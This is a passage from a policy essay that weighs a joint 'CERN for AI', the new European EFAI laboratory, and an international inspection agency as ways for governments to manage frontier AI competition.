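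They also argue that the partnership needn't match American spending. It could concentrate on new methods and on reliable AI for industries that can't tolerate many errors. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral as companies that came close to the frontier for less money. This is a plausible way to build a useful product, but a less convincing way to stay at the frontier, because richer competitors can copy a good method and run it on more chips.

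Europe has since started a project of this kind. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a statement from the French presidency, says the initiative will combine public computing power and private investment in a research laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory will work on frontier models, has more than €1 billion in initial funding and should open in the second quarter of 2027.

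EFAI has little money for frontier AI. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports private commitments of €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year. The *Blueprint* projects that one leading training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028. Using public supercomputers would lower EFAI's costs, but it would need far more money and supercomputer capacity to keep up with the leading companies.

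### Easing the race or joining it

Abecassis and colleagues expect their partnership to give its members more influence over international rules, so that the United States and China can't write them alone. They hope it would attract researchers by developing AI responsibly and push competitors to do the same. But they also list stronger military capabilities among the benefits. At the Paris summit where the seven countries launched EFAI, French President Emmanuel Macron said of Europe's competition with the United States and China that "we want to win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

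The new project's effect on the US–China race would depend on how far it was behind the two countries. If they agreed to stop building stronger models for a year, a European laboratory 18 months behind could carry on without catching up. One six months behind would catch up halfway through the pause, so the two countries would need its agreement before they stopped. The project would therefore make a pause harder to arrange if it succeeded, and would have little influence over the leaders if it didn't. It would do the most for safety by discovering methods that American and Chinese companies wanted to copy, which might not require a frontier model of its own.

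Middle powers can also cooperate on a more modest goal than reaching the frontier. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that together they can keep some choice between American and Chinese technology. Britain isn't a founder of EFAI, but Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should help bring such countries together.

A project that included the United States, such as Forethought's, would start at the frontier. But it could make a later agreement with China less likely. In the earlier worked example, a leader with a 70% chance of winning does better by sharing, but one with an 80% chance would rather race. Allies' chips and engineers could raise the American chance by that much. This is a problem for Brundage's plan to start with allies and add China later, because the allies' success could remove the American motive for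 letting China in. China would also have more reason to sabotage the project.

### Inspectors without a laboratory

Governments could also agree on limits and create an agency to check compliance. They might forbid training runs above a certain size, or AI that improves itself without human approval. Each country would keep its own laboratories, model weights and engineers, so they wouldn't have to settle who owned a shared model or who could switch it off.

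Such arrangements could not promise access to the world's best model, which is a joint laboratory's main reward for good behaviour. Their inspectors would still have to find hidden chips, and they would have less contact with leading research, so they might not recognise a new kind of secret project.

An agency has some political support. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. This tentative proposal falls far short of an agency whose inspectors can enter an American or Chinese data centre at a day's notice.

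Some advocates of binding limits argued in 2026 that a "CERN for AI" distracts from this work. They start from two premises: catastrophe could be only months or a few years away, and AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. They then consider the main things that people mean by the label:

- **A merger of all the leading companies, combined with a pause.** This would make AI much safer, but the companies' leaders would not give up control. Even Mistral, which is well behind the frontier, would probably resist.
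- **A new public laboratory that tries to catch up.** Governments might well pay for this, but it would probably stay two or three generations behind and have little effect on how the leaders behave.
- **A centre for safety research.** This is realistic too, but nobody would have to act on its findings.

They conclude that no realistic version would do much for safety. They therefore recommend that campaigners ask directly for international "red lines", limits that no developer may cross, and then for an agency to enforce them.

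The argument is convincing about catch-up laboratories. EFAI's supporters talk mainly about independence and competitiveness, and nothing in its design would slow an American or Chinese company. The claim that a merger is extremely unlikely at present is also correct.

But an inspection agency faces much the same choice between what is realistic and what would work. Governments may soon agree to voluntary testing and incident reports, which would do little to stop a determined country. A ban with intrusive inspections would do far more, but neither Washington nor Beijing has accepted one. An agency does have the advantage of being able to start with weak powers and gain stronger ones later.

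Historical precedent gives mixed support for agreeing on limits before creating the institution. Governments signed a general convention on protecting the ozone layer in 1985 and added binding limits on particular chemicals two years later. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, eleven years before countries signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it now helps to enforce.

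Research is still part of the bottleneck, because inspectors lack some of the tools they would need. A joint safety laboratory could develop them, and Bucknall and colleagues consider verification one of the most suitable areas for rivals to work on together. The objection that such a laboratory would be a distraction is weak, because an inspection agency would depend on its work.

### Plans for a sudden change in politics

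Defenders of larger plans can reply that today's politics are a poor guide to what governments would accept after a severe accident or a frightening advance. Trump's view of guardrails, for example, softened within two months in 2026. If both governments suddenly wanted to build AI together, they might have only a few months to decide who would host the computers, who would hold the votes and what would happen if a partner left.

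Preparation has helped in other crises. After Chernobyl, governments quickly agreed on a convention on reporting nuclear accidents, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subject in 1985. By contrast, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which proposed a system for controlling atomic energy, was prepared in about two months and left the system's timing open. Better preparation might not have saved that plan, because Stalin was determined to have a bomb, so a finished design is useful only if both governments already want an agreement.

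Planning costs little compared with building a laboratory, but it takes the time of a small group of experts who could be working on inspections instead. Governments can also take the attractive part of a plan and drop the rest, as the European Commission did when it used the CERN comparison to promote data centres. A detailed plan for an American-led laboratory could help the United States build one and then leave China out.

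The most useful work now is on problems that a shared laboratory and an inspection agency would both have to solve, such as counting chips, protecting model weights and building devices that both countries trust. Governments could use the results even if they never built anything together. Detailed rules for voting and profits are less urgent, because they would depend on who was ahead when negotiations began.
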